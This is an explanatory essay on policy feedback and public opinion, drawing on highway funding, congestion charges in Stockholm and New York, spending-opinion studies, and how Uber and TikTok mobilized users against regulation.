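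### A tax reserved for roads

By the 1950s almost everyone in the road business wanted a national highway system, but they disagreed about who should pay for it. Trucking, oil and tire companies fought a bill that would have raised their taxes, and in July 1955 the House defeated it by 292 to 123. A revised bill passed the House the next year by 388 to 19. It eased the burden on truckers and reserved the money from fuel and other motor taxes for highways.

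The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorized $25 billion for 41,000 miles of Interstate highways, with the federal government paying 90 percent of the cost. Congress raised the fuel tax from 2 to 3 cents a gallon and put the revenue into a new Highway Trust Fund. A dedicated tax and trust fund also protect Social Security. New roads encouraged driving, and the tax on the fuel drivers bought paid for more roads.

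The fund gave several industries and agencies a common interest. Construction companies got contracts, and carmakers and oil companies got customers. State highway departments could build roads while paying only ten cents of every dollar spent. They also employed engineers whose careers depended on building more. Some departments still have a reputation for favoring highways. In November 2026, more than two dozen advocacy groups asked New York's governor to appoint an outside panel to overhaul the state's transportation department, saying its highway-first approach had left too few alternatives to driving (Jefferson, 2026, *Advocates Urge Gov. Hochul To Order Outside Overhaul of Car-First State DOT*).

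The larger constituency was in the suburbs. Federal mortgage insurance favored new houses on the edges of cities, and highways made it practical to live there. The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18 percent. Yearly trips on public transportation fell from about 23 billion in 1946 to fewer than 7 billion in 1972. Spread-out suburbs had too few passengers for frequent buses, and more families bought cars because the buses were infrequent. A family that disliked driving could still have reason to oppose a higher fuel tax, since it would have to pay the tax or move.

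Giulio Mattioli and colleagues, in *The political economy of car dependence* (2020), divide car dependence into five parts: the car industry, road building, urban sprawl, public transportation and the culture of car ownership. They argue that the connections between these parts keep the system in place. Car factories, for example, have such high fixed costs that manufacturers need to sell in large volumes, which gives them a reason to press governments for roads. Officials then come to treat decisions that favor cars as technical matters instead of political choices. The paper reviews other research and does not measure how much each part contributes, but it helps explain why changing only one part may achieve little. Electric cars, for instance, change what the industry makes but do not bring public transportation to suburbs that lack it.

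### Highway revolts and a frozen fuel tax

The highway program provoked opposition when it reached the cities. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors cancelled most of the city's planned freeways after residents protested. In 1970 Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts, who had once run the state's public works department, halted most highway construction in and around Boston. Interstate construction displaced roughly a million people nationwide, many of them in Black neighborhoods that had less power to stop it.

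The freeway revolts were self-undermining feedback, since the highway program created its own opponents by demolishing homes. Families about to lose their houses clearly faced the concentrated losses Pierson described. The protesters stopped particular roads from being built, but national traffic continued to grow.

In 1973 Congress let cities give up planned urban Interstates and receive federal money for transit instead. It also allowed them to spend part of the Highway Trust Fund on buses and, later, rail. In 1982 it raised the fuel tax by five cents a gallon and set aside one cent for transit. Transit agencies, which had been rivals of the highway builders, now also had an interest in the fund, so opening it to them may have strengthened its political support.

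Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. The tax is not linked to inflation and has since lost more than half its value, while newer cars use less fuel per mile or none at all. Between 2008 and 2021 Congress moved about $275 billion into the Highway Trust Fund to keep it solvent, nearly all of it from general revenue. Major groups in the highway lobby, including the Chamber of Commerce and the American Trucking Associations, have asked for a higher fuel tax. Legislators have kept it low because they are more afraid of drivers, who see the price of fuel every time they fill the tank.

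### Milan's ban on older diesels

Drivers can also punish a government that restricts their cars. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) found this in Milan, where the center-left mayor announced a restricted zone called Area B in July 2018. The zone covers 72 percent of the city's area and 97 percent of its residents. It bars the most polluting vehicles on weekdays between 7:30 a.m. and 7:30 p.m. The League, a right-wing populist party, collected signatures to abolish it.

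In January 2021 the researchers surveyed 1,073 car owners. Of these, 293 had owned a diesel car built to the "Euro 4" emission standard, which the ban covered. The main comparison group had similar cars that remained legal: gasoline Euro 4 models and both kinds of the newer Euro 5. Diesel owners might vote differently from gasoline owners anyway, and so might people with older cars, so the researchers compared differences:

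effect of the ban = (diesel − gasoline, among Euro 4 owners) − (diesel − gasoline, among Euro 5 owners)

The ban made owners of the affected diesels 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the League in the European election of May 2019. These owners reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 percent of a typical resident's yearly income. They were no less concerned about the environment than other owners, which suggests that they objected to paying so much of the cost. Most of the League's new voters had not previously supported any of the main parties.

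The ban did not reach Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, so their owners were reacting partly to a future loss when they voted, as pensioners had with the Medicare surtax in 1989. Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely than unaffected owners to support the League. That fits Pierson's observation that governments can buy off resistance, but owners had to apply for compensation, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. Respondents also had to recall a vote from twenty months earlier. The study does not show that the mayor's party lost votes overall, because residents without banned cars may have welcomed the cleaner air.

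### Stockholm tries a charge before voting on it

Researchers could follow opinion for much longer in Stockholm than in Milan, where diesel owners voted within a year of the announcement. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) recounts that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls. The small Green Party then demanded a trial of tolls as a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government. Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win, but the vote was set for after the trial.

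The trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city, up to €6 a day, according to TransportXtra. Traffic across the boundary fell by 22 percent and congestion by 30 to 50 percent. Just before the trial, 34 percent of people said they would probably or most likely vote for permanent charges, but in September 53 percent voted for them. By then the city had stopped charging and traffic had nearly returned to its old level, so voters had seen the streets with and without the charges.

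Support reached about 70 percent by 2011, the opposite of a thermostatic response. Eliasson found that drivers' discovery of unexpected benefits explained only a small part of the change. People's beliefs about what the charges did had hardly moved, and support had grown in every group, regardless of how much its members paid. Many people did not notice that they had changed. Their later self-reports left out about three-quarters of the fall in car trips and more than half of the shift in attitudes.

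Eliasson suggests that the public came to see the charge as an environmental measure and an ordinary part of city life instead of a new tax. Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charges, resembled those in Stockholm before the trial, so experience of the charge probably mattered. His six surveys covered slightly different areas, but he found that this made little difference.

Politicians also gained a stake in the charges. The center-right parties that had opposed the charges won the 2006 election and kept them, as they had promised if the referendum passed. They then negotiated a ten-year infrastructure package worth about €10 billion, which used revenue from the charges for a new highway bypass. By 2013 they had agreed to raise the charges and also to pay for a subway extension.

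Stockholm may have been unusually well suited to a congestion charge. Its congestion was severe, and residents tried the charge before voting on it. Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008 voted without a trial, and about three-quarters of voters in each city rejected the idea. In Gothenburg, Sweden, where traffic was lighter, opinion was evenly divided after a year of charges, according to KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. Fifty-seven percent voted against the charges in a 2014 referendum, but the city kept them, and they were helping to pay for new infrastructure.

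### New York's first two years

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. Governor Kathy Hochul had halted an earlier, more expensive version in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start. Voters supported that decision by nearly two to one, according to *Congestion pricing* (Brachfeld 2024).

Polls taken after the toll began do not clearly show that New York repeated Stockholm's experience, because Siena College changed its question. In December 2024, Siena asked city voters whether they supported the governor's plan to bring in the toll, and they opposed it by 56 to 32 percent, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2025). In March it asked whether the toll should remain or end, and they favored keeping it by 42 to 35 percent, NY1 (2025) reported. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked city voters that same month whether they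 supported the toll itself and found a majority against it, much as it had in 2018, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018).

| Poll | Voters | Question | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2018 | City | Support or oppose | 42% | 52% |
| Siena, December 2024 | City | Support or oppose | 32% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2025 | City | Support or oppose | 41% | 54% |
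| Siena, March 2025 | City | Keep or end | 42% | 35% |
| Siena, December 2024 | State | Support or oppose | 29% | 51% |
| Siena, March 2025 | State | Keep or end | 33% | 40% |
| Siena, May 2025 | State | Keep or end | 39% | 41% |
| Siena, June 2025 | State | Keep or end | 37% | 44% |

An early 2025 poll for the Partnership for New York City, a business group, found that only 27 percent of voters statewide supported congestion pricing, but 59 percent thought President Trump should allow it to continue. Many New Yorkers evidently disliked the toll but still did not want Washington to remove it. Siena College polls, which used the same question about keeping the toll from March on, showed statewide support rising until May and then slipping. Siena College (2025) found in June that city voters still leaned toward keeping the toll and suburban voters toward ending it. So the toll had gained some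 acceptance in its first six months, but fell far short of the majority support that Stockholm's charge won in about the same time.

The toll has survived mainly because of the courts and the agency that collects the money. Trump's transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, demanded in February and April 2025 that New York stop charging drivers. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, sued. It stood to lose a toll that raised $500 million in its first year (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*) and supports up to $15 billion in borrowing (West Side Spirit, *Congestion Pricing Stays*). Reserving the revenue has thus given transit a determined institutional defender, as the 1956 law did for highways.

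Trump's opposition may also have helped. Trotter (2026) writes in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* that Hochul became the toll's most visible champion after he attacked it. On the toll's first anniversary, her office announced that traffic in the zone had fallen by 11 percent, in a statement that 100 Percent Bronx reprinted as *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026).

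On March 3, 2026, Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA and restored the federal approval that Duffy had tried to withdraw. Newsday reported that he wrote it was hard to imagine "more arbitrary and capricious decision making". According to CBS News, he left room for future attempts to end the program. In July an appeals court rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties, which had argued that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel.

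The federal government appealed Liman's decision in June 2026, arguing that an agency can revoke an approval when its priorities change, according to *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026). If the appeal succeeds, the government could end the toll regardless of what New Yorkers now think of it. But on November 18 the Federal Highway Administration offered other large cities $100 million in grants to reduce congestion, and they can use the money for tolls like New York's, according to *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026).

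## Whether established programs weaken the public's corrective response

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew after drivers began paying it. Pensions, health services and schools are larger programs and have had far longer to change what people expect from government. If living with a program makes people want it, the public should object less to growth in large, old or universal programs than to growth in new or narrow ones.

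A small extension of the thermostat model makes the prediction exact. Suppose that each extra unit of policy raises the public's preferred level, P*, by f units, and that people notice only a share n of the increase. The relative preference, R, then changes as follows:

change in R = (f − n) × change in policy

If people notice everything (n = 1) and their preferred level does not change (f = 0), a program that grows by 10 units lowers R by 10. If f is 0.6, R falls by only 4. If f is 1, R does not change, and if f is above 1, R rises, which is accelerating feedback. If f is negative, R falls by more than 10, which is self-undermining feedback.

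The same arithmetic shows how the public can respond thermostatically each year and still come to accept a larger program over decades. Suppose a health service normally grows by 3 units a year and P* also rises by 3. After 30 such years the service is 90 units larger and R has not changed. But if the government adds 8 units in one year while P* rises by only 3, R falls by 5 and the public asks for restraint.

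### Spending and opinion in three countries

Soroka and Wlezien estimated the public's response to spending separately for several policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada, using 14 to 26 yearly observations per area. They compared net support for more spending with actual spending, allowing for a steady trend and, depending on the area, for economic conditions or dislike of Russia. The table gives the change in net support, in percentage points, when spending rose by one billion dollars or pounds after inflation. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

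| Area | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | −0.2 | −15.0 | +4.0* |
| Health | −0.1 | −4.0 | −0.4* |
| Education | −0.4 | −5.6 | −0.5* |
| Welfare | −0.8 | – | −1.2 |
| Environment | −1.7 | – | −6.3 |
| Cities | −1.2 | – | – |
| Roads or transport | – | −3.3* | −1.9* |

The sizes of the responses can't be compared across spending areas, because a billion dollars is a large change in aid to cities and a small one in health spending. But the British and American publics clearly responded in nearly every area, while the Canadian public responded in only two. Soroka and Wlezien had expected a weaker response in Canada because of its federal system, in which provinces run most social programs, but three countries are too few to confirm that explanation.

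People might also react to the general direction of social spending rather than to any particular program. To check, Soroka and Wlezien divided each area's spending into a part that moved with other social spending and a part specific to that area. In Britain, an additional £1 billion of either kind of health spending lowered net support by about 4 points. Americans responded to welfare spending in particular, but for education and the environment they responded only to the part that moved with other social spending.

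An established universal program can still face a strong thermostatic response. The National Health Service did, though it already covered everyone and was 30 years old when the British data begin. American welfare programs, whose recipients had little political power, also faced a strong response. The comparison does not include pensions, which have some of the most committed defenders.

The same estimates show how fast P* was rising. If the British government had frozen health spending, net support for more would have risen by 4.1 points a year. Each extra £1 billion lowered it by 4.0 points, so spending had to grow by about £1 billion a year to keep net support steady. The same calculation for the United States gives about $8 billion a year for health, $4 billion for welfare and $1.4 billion for education. The British public therefore resisted unusually large increases in health spending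 while coming to expect a bigger service every year.

The reason P* rose is harder to identify, because the trend in these models captures anything that increases steadily, including incomes, the number of old people, new medical treatments and the habit of relying on the service. If policy feedback works slowly, it will appear in the trend and leave the estimated response to spending unchanged. These tests are therefore poor at detecting feedback that might offset the thermostatic response, although they detect the response itself well.

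Economic conditions may be enough to explain why the American public's preferred level of welfare spending (P*) has risen. In *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, Wlezien and Soroka (2019) reason that P* must have risen because spending had grown over the decades while the public's desire for more had stayed roughly level. They found that economic conditions accounted for the rise, that growing income inequality held it back, and that individual characteristics mattered little. P* can therefore rise even for a program with weak defenders.

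### When the parties stop disagreeing

Few people follow budgets closely. In *Beyond the Thermostat* (2018), Coggins, Stimson and colleagues argue that Americans don't need to, because they can assume that government grows under Democratic presidents and shrinks under Republican ones. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins and colleagues call this an "implied thermostatic model".

Their example places policies on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Democratic governments choose 30 and Republican governments choose 70. A third of the public prefers a policy to the left of 30, a third prefers one between 30 and 70, and a third prefers one to the right of 70. A pollster asks everyone whether the government should do more or less. Under a Democrat, only the left-wing third says "more". Under a Republican, the middle third says it too, so the share answering "more" rises from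 33 to 67 percent even though nobody's preferred policy has changed.

To test the idea, Coggins and colleagues combined 364 survey questions, which pollsters had asked 7,693 times in all, into yearly measures of how liberal the public was on 66 topics. They calculated the average yearly change on each topic, reversing the sign for years under Republican presidents, so a negative number means opinion tended to move away from the president's party.

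| Topic | Average yearly change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | −2.39 | 0.016 |
| Social welfare | −0.80 | 0.033 |
| Health | −0.48 | 0.012 |
| Education | −0.15 | 0.171 |
| Social Security | −0.08 | 0.362 |
| Science and technology | +1.52 | 0.050 |

Public opinion moved in the thermostatic direction on 20 of the 21 topics on which the parties regularly disagree, significantly so on about half of them. It showed no significant thermostatic response on any of the ten topics on which the parties had disagreed only occasionally or not at all, which included education, Social Security and science.

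Coggins and colleagues attribute the Social Security result to Republicans, who stopped opposing the program after it became popular. People could then no longer infer from a change of president whether benefits would rise or fall. If this is right, a constituency can weaken the thermostat without changing anyone's preferred level. The constituency makes attacking the program too risky for politicians, so the public loses the party conflict it uses to guess what the government is doing. Medicare and Medicaid are also large and decades old, but the parties have kept fighting over health care, and opinion on health has kept moving against the president's party.

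The Social Security estimate is too imprecise to establish this. It rests on 31 years of data and has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, wide enough to include a response as large as the one for health. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting of topics is partly subjective. They say Republicans have neither cut Social Security nor proposed cuts in their platforms, which is hard to reconcile with the cuts Reagan signed in 1983. The test also compares presidents rather than budgets, so if benefits grow under both parties, it cannot detect a public reaction to the growth itself.

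### High and low spenders

Comparisons between countries might reveal effects that build up too slowly to appear in yearly data from one country. In 1996 and 2006 the International Social Survey Programme asked people whether they wanted more or less government spending in several areas, reminding them that "much more" might require a tax increase. Twenty-one OECD countries took part in at least one year, and 13 in both.

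The survey questioned different people each time, so nobody could track changes in individuals' opinions. Political scientists instead built a pseudo-panel, which follows types of people. They sorted each country's respondents into 27 groups by age, education and social class, with three categories for each, and averaged the answers within each group. They could then compare, for example, young working-class people with little schooling in 1996 with people of the same description in 2006.

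The answers ran from −2 (much less spending) to +2 (much more). The table shows how the average answer differed when a government had spent an extra 1 percent of GDP over the previous five years, either on the program in question or on social policy as a whole. The estimates control for economic growth, unemployment and inequality. An asterisk again marks estimates that are not significant at the 0.05 level.

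| Support for more spending on | Extra spending on that program | Extra social spending overall |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | −0.08 | −0.05* |
| Health | −0.06* | −0.03* |
| Pensions | +0.01* | −0.12 |
| Education | −0.03* | +0.12 |

People in countries that spent more on unemployment benefits were less eager to increase them. This could be a thermostatic response, but self-undermining feedback would produce the same result. The pattern for health was similar but depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

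Pensions are the best evidence that established programs avoid the public's corrective response, since people in countries with expensive pensions were no less likely than people elsewhere to want more spending on them. But the margins of error for pensions and unemployment benefits overlap, so the public's response to the two programs may not differ. People were also less eager for higher pensions where total social spending was high, so the corrective response may still apply to pensions as part of a larger welfare budget.

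The positive result for education came from total social spending, not spending on schools, so it may not be accelerating feedback. People in countries with costly pensions may simply think that schools have been neglected. The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out groups with fewer than 20 respondents.

Comparisons between countries can even suggest accelerating feedback where there is none. Suppose P* is 60 in one country and 40 in another, for reasons unrelated to policy, and each government provides 90 percent of what its public wants. The first country spends 54 and has an R of 6. The second spends 36 and has an R of 4. The public that gets more also wants a larger increase, although spending has not changed anyone's preferences.

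Avoiding this mistake requires estimating the effect of opinion on policy and the effect of policy on opinion together. Breznau (2017), in *Positive returns and equilibrium*, tried this with the same international surveys, OECD spending figures and a measure of how far benefits let people live without relying on wages. He concluded that the self-reinforcing process Pierson described can accompany retrenchment as well as expansion. After a government cuts a program, the public might eventually want less of it, instead of reacting with the backlash that the thermostatic model predicts. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Breznau was testing whether a stable two-way system is plausible, and he stresses that such a system is difficult to model.

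### Before and after a Swedish reform

A sudden reform lets researchers question people shortly before and after a policy changes. Bendz (2015), in *Paying Attention to Politics*, did this when Sweden introduced a consumer-choice system in primary health care in 2009 and 2010. Support for further privatization of health care fell after the reform, mainly among people on the right. People on the left did not respond thermostatically.

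People on the left may still have noticed the reform. Those who already wanted less privatization would have wanted less afterward too, and a question about direction doesn't measure whether they now felt more strongly. The outer groups in Coggins and colleagues' example likewise give the same answer whichever party governs. Some people on the right, however, had wanted more privatization and may have decided that they now had enough.

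Bendz's results therefore support the thermostatic model for a new policy, at least among people whose preferred level of policy was close to what the government did. They don't show whether the response would have weakened after patients had spent twenty years choosing their clinics.

### What questions about "more" or "less" cannot measure

The surveys in all these tests mostly ask people whether they want more or less than they have now. Bartels, in *The Opinion-Policy Disconnect*, found that the public in each of 23 countries wanted more spending on health, education and pensions in every year of the survey. That would happen if the public's preferred level of spending (P*) stayed ahead of policy as programs grew, but also if people did not know how much their governments already spent.

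Suppose a program grows from 100 to 140 over a generation. Four different publics might respond as follows:

| Public | P* | What people think policy is | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its preferred level rises with the program | 110 → 150 | 100 → 140 | +10 → +10 |
| It does not notice the growth | 110 → 110 | 100 → 100 | +10 → +10 |
| It always wanted a large program | 150 → 150 | 100 → 140 | +50 → +10 |
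| It notices and its preferred level stays put | 110 → 110 | 100 → 140 | +10 → −30 |

A single poll at the end of the period would show the same R in the first three cases. A long series of polls would show which public had always wanted a large program, because demand for more would have fallen as the program grew. But even a perfect series could not distinguish a rising preferred level (f and n both 1) from unnoticed growth (f and n both 0), because f − n is zero in both cases.

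The answer "the same as now" is also hard to interpret. In 2006, 60 percent of Danes wanted to keep spending on unemployment benefits unchanged. They may have been satisfied with a generous program or thought the unemployed did not deserve more. Some people choose the middle answer because they are unsure.

Researchers would do better to ask people about P* directly, in units they understand. Hardly anyone knows how many billions a country should spend on pensions, but many people have a view on the age at which workers should be able to retire, or on how much of their old wage a pension should replace. Researchers should also ask what people think the program provides now. The two answers together would show whether people had come to want more or had failed to notice a change.

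Pollsters can also ask about the same proposal repeatedly, as they did with permanent road charges in Stockholm. Because the proposal stays the same, a change in the answers reflects a change in what people want. *Positive or Negative Policy Feedbacks?* (Fernández and Jaime-Castillo, 2013) takes a related approach to pensions. It compares attitudes toward practical reforms across countries, because most earlier research had used questions that did not reflect the choices governments were debating. Asking people to choose between packages with stated benefits and taxes would go further, since respondents could not ask for more of everything.

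Analysts also need to measure attention, because it may change at the same time as policy. *Issue salience and feedback effects* (2024), a study of 28 European countries from 2010 to 2020, argues that passing a pension reform affects how important people consider pensions. If a reform makes people pay more attention, n rises, and a program that had long seemed to provoke no thermostatic response could suddenly face a strong one. An analyst who looked only at R might conclude that the program had lost its supporters.

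Even good measures of P*, the public's preferred level of policy, would not show that a program had raised it. Researchers would need to compare similar people who joined the program at different times, ideally by chance, and survey them for many years. Oregon's Medicaid lottery created such groups, but they stayed comparable for less than two years, which is too short to learn whether a decade of coverage changes what people think the government should provide.

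## Uber and TikTok: users as defenders of a digital service

Private services, like government programs, can gain defenders. Most Americans under 65 get health insurance through an employer, so a plan to replace it with a public program threatens something they already have. In *The Divided Welfare State* (2002), Jacob Hacker argued that private health and pension benefits had deeply influenced the politics of public ones.

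The order in which public and private benefits arrived mattered. Social Security began before most workers had a company pension, so employers built their plans around it. Private health insurance spread before any large public program existed. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the program covered elderly people whom employers' plans had mostly left out. By then insurers, employers and the unions that had bargained for good coverage all had reasons to protect the private system. Barack Obama later promised that people who liked their health plans could keep them. When insurers canceled several million individual policies in 2013 because of the Affordable Care Act's new rules, the broken promise did lasting damage to the law.

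People who defend employers' plans are also defending a public subsidy, because the government doesn't tax the money that employers spend on them. Ride-hailing apps and social networks are a better test of whether a commercial service can build a constituency, because they need little from the government except permission to operate.

### Platform power

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, use the term "platform power" for the political influence a company gains when many consumers rely on it for goods, services or information. They think politicians hesitate to regulate Google because they are afraid of annoying voters who use it every day. Political scientists have usually traced business influence to lobbying and donations, or to politicians' fear that companies will invest elsewhere. Neither fully explains this hesitation, since Google employs relatively few people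 and is not going to stop investing in its search engine.

Customers of a large platform tend to side with the company against regulators because they both depend on it and appreciate it. Popularity or dependence alone does not give a company this protection. People love Lego but can do without it, and they depend on their electricity company but want the state to stop it from overcharging them.

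According to Culpepper and Thelen, that alliance breaks when people discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, or when a dispute leads them to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, where taxes pay for generous public services, unions accused Uber of relying on drivers who evaded tax. The unions' comic videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left in 2017.

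The theory is hard to refute if every defeat of a platform counts as proof that voters were thinking as citizens. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platforms are too new for a systematic test and use their cases as illustrations. Their comparison with Airbnb, the home-rental service, is more useful because the theory predicts the result. Airbnb's guests mostly live and vote somewhere else, and mayors in several countries have regulated it more strictly than Uber. But rentals to tourists also take homes off the local market, which gave residents a complaint they did not have against Uber.

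A company also needs time to acquire loyal users. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) describes how German taxi associations went to court almost as soon as Uber introduced its cheap service with unlicensed drivers in 2014. By March 2015, a court had effectively banned that service nationwide. So few drivers had signed up that even in Munich customers faced long waits. In American cities, Uber started without asking permission, and more drivers brought lower prices and more riders before officials had agreed on any rules. This growth is an example of the increasing returns that Arthur described, which the courts in Germany stopped early.

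### New York's two votes on a cap

In the summer of 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting how many cars Uber and similar companies could add each year. Uber had 2 million members in the city and was gaining 25,000 a week, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015). The company added a "De Blasio's Uber" tab to its app, which showed waits of 25 minutes. Uber told users that the cap would cause such waits and asked them to email the mayor and City Council, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

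Uber also paid for television advertisements and hired consultants who had beaten de Blasio in a fight over charter schools. Governor Andrew Cuomo publicly opposed the cap. Shortly before the council was to vote, the city dropped the plan in return for a four-month traffic study, as Kokalitcheva reported in *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor* (2015). The study cost $2 million and its findings favored Uber, according to Fortune (2016). Council members faced the riders' emails, the advertisements and the governor's opposition at the same time, so nobody can say how much the emails contributed.

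In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licenses for a year. Uber had fewer allies than in 2015, even though it had far more vehicles in the city. According to WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles*, a reprinted *New York Times* report, the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from 63,000 to more than 100,000. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves within several months, and friends and relatives blamed the difficulty of earning a living among so many competitors. Corey Johnson, the council speaker, had opposed a cap in 2015 but now led the effort to pass one. He said Uber's own drivers supported the legislation because they were struggling too. Cuomo did not object this time, and Uber officials admitted that they had not gone after the mayor as hard.

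Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call Uber a "surrogate" for riders and drivers, who are too scattered to have power of their own. The company can mobilize them in large numbers, but it does so for rules that suit the company. This fits what happened in New York, where riders had no organization like AARP to fight the cap when Uber held back, and the drivers had found other allies.

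Johnson repeatedly pointed out that the 2018 cap would not take any car off the road. The 2015 plan would not have either, but the fleet had grown so much by 2018 that riders had less reason to worry about longer waits. The cap is still in force. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), the only new licenses generally available are for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The average wait for an Uber or Lyft was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, well within the range since 2018.

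### Austin and California

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks, as taxi drivers already did. Supporters of Uber and Lyft forced a referendum by collecting more than 25,000 signatures for a weaker ordinance. Both companies said they would leave Austin if they lost. Their campaign spent $8.6 million and its opponents about $125,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?* The San Antonio Report noted that users received emails, texts, letters and phone calls reminding them to vote.

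The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that on May 7, 2016, 48,673 people voted against the companies' ordinance and 38,539 voted for it. The companies had spent about $223 for each vote they won. A former council member who had campaigned against them said their approach was "not how we do democracy in this city". The remark appeals to people as citizens rather than consumers, but it does not show why they voted as they did. Fewer than 90,000 people voted, and many riders may have stayed home.

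Uber and Lyft stopped operating in Austin two days after the vote. They returned in May 2017, when the governor signed a law that overrode local rules (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies*, 2017) and gave the companies what Austin's voters had refused them.

A 2019 California law known as AB5 made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies put Proposition 22 on the 2020 ballot to exempt their drivers. They messaged customers and drivers through their apps, and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the state, according to PBS. LAist reported that Uber drivers at times had to tap "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK" before they could pick up passengers. The measure passed by 58 to 42 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define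 rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020).

| Referendum | Spent for the companies' side | Spent against | Vote for the companies' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2016 | $8.6 million | About $125,000 | 44% |
| California, 2020 | $202.9 million | $19.7 million | 58% |

Money alone cannot explain both results, since the companies outspent their opponents by about 69 to 1 in Austin and lost, and by about 10 to 1 in California and won. The ballot questions differed. Austin's voters could keep a safety rule by voting no. In California, Courthouse News reported, the companies promised drivers guaranteed earnings of 120 percent of the minimum wage and health subsidies for some of them. A voter could therefore side with Uber and feel generous toward its drivers, although unions said the drivers would have gained much more as employees.

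The California Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, so the companies no longer need their riders' loyalty to protect it.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

TikTok, a short-video app, counted 170 million American users in 2024. Members of Congress feared that China's government could use the app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. On March 7, 2024, a House committee was about to vote on a bill that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok showed users a message warning of a "total ban" and helped them call their representatives. The calls, many from teenagers, overwhelmed some congressional offices. The committee approved the bill that day, 50 to 0.

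The full House passed the bill the following week by 352 to 65. President Biden signed a revised version on April 24 in a package that included foreign aid. The calls may have helped the bill, because some legislators took them as proof that a foreign-owned app could mobilize Americans at will. Many callers were also too young to vote. And the bill gave users and ByteDance different interests, since a sale would let users keep the app but end ByteDance's control of it.

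The Pew Research Center asked American adults four times whether the government should ban TikTok.

| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Fall 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Three-quarters of the decline came before the phone campaign and the law, so that part cannot be an effect of the campaign or a thermostatic response to the law. The first survey took place the week a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive for about five hours, and support may have been unusually high then.

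Users were much less likely than other people to support a ban, by 19 to 60 percent in March 2023 and by 12 to 45 percent in early 2025. Using the app did not necessarily cause this gap, because people who distrust Chinese companies are less likely to install it. The change over time is more revealing. The percentages imply that users grew from about 24 to 33 percent of the people surveyed:

March 2023: 0.24 × 19 + 0.76 × 60 ≈ 50

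Early 2025: 0.33 × 12 + 0.67 × 45 ≈ 34

If neither users nor non-users had changed their minds, the growth in users would have lowered support by about 4 points. Changed opinions among non-users account for about 10 points of the 16-point decline. Because these people had no account to lose, the decline is weak evidence that dependence on TikTok was building a constituency.

### The president's delay

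The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale. TikTok went offline the next evening and returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. On his first day in office, Trump ordered a 75-day delay even though that condition had not been met, and he kept extending it throughout the year.

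Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020. He changed his position in March 2024, soon after meeting Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm held a large stake in ByteDance, though Trump said they had not discussed the app. He later said he had "a warm spot" for TikTok because he believed it had helped him with young voters. A sale also needed China's approval, so it became part of his trade negotiations.

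Users may have influenced Trump simply by being an audience he wanted to keep, which is how Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to work. In his last days in office, Biden left it to Trump to enforce the TikTok law that Biden had signed, which also fits their theory. But Trump had other reasons to keep TikTok running, and nobody can tell how much its users mattered to him.

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Critics doubt that the arrangement satisfies the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm. Still, users kept their app and ByteDance gave up majority ownership, roughly as Congress had asked.

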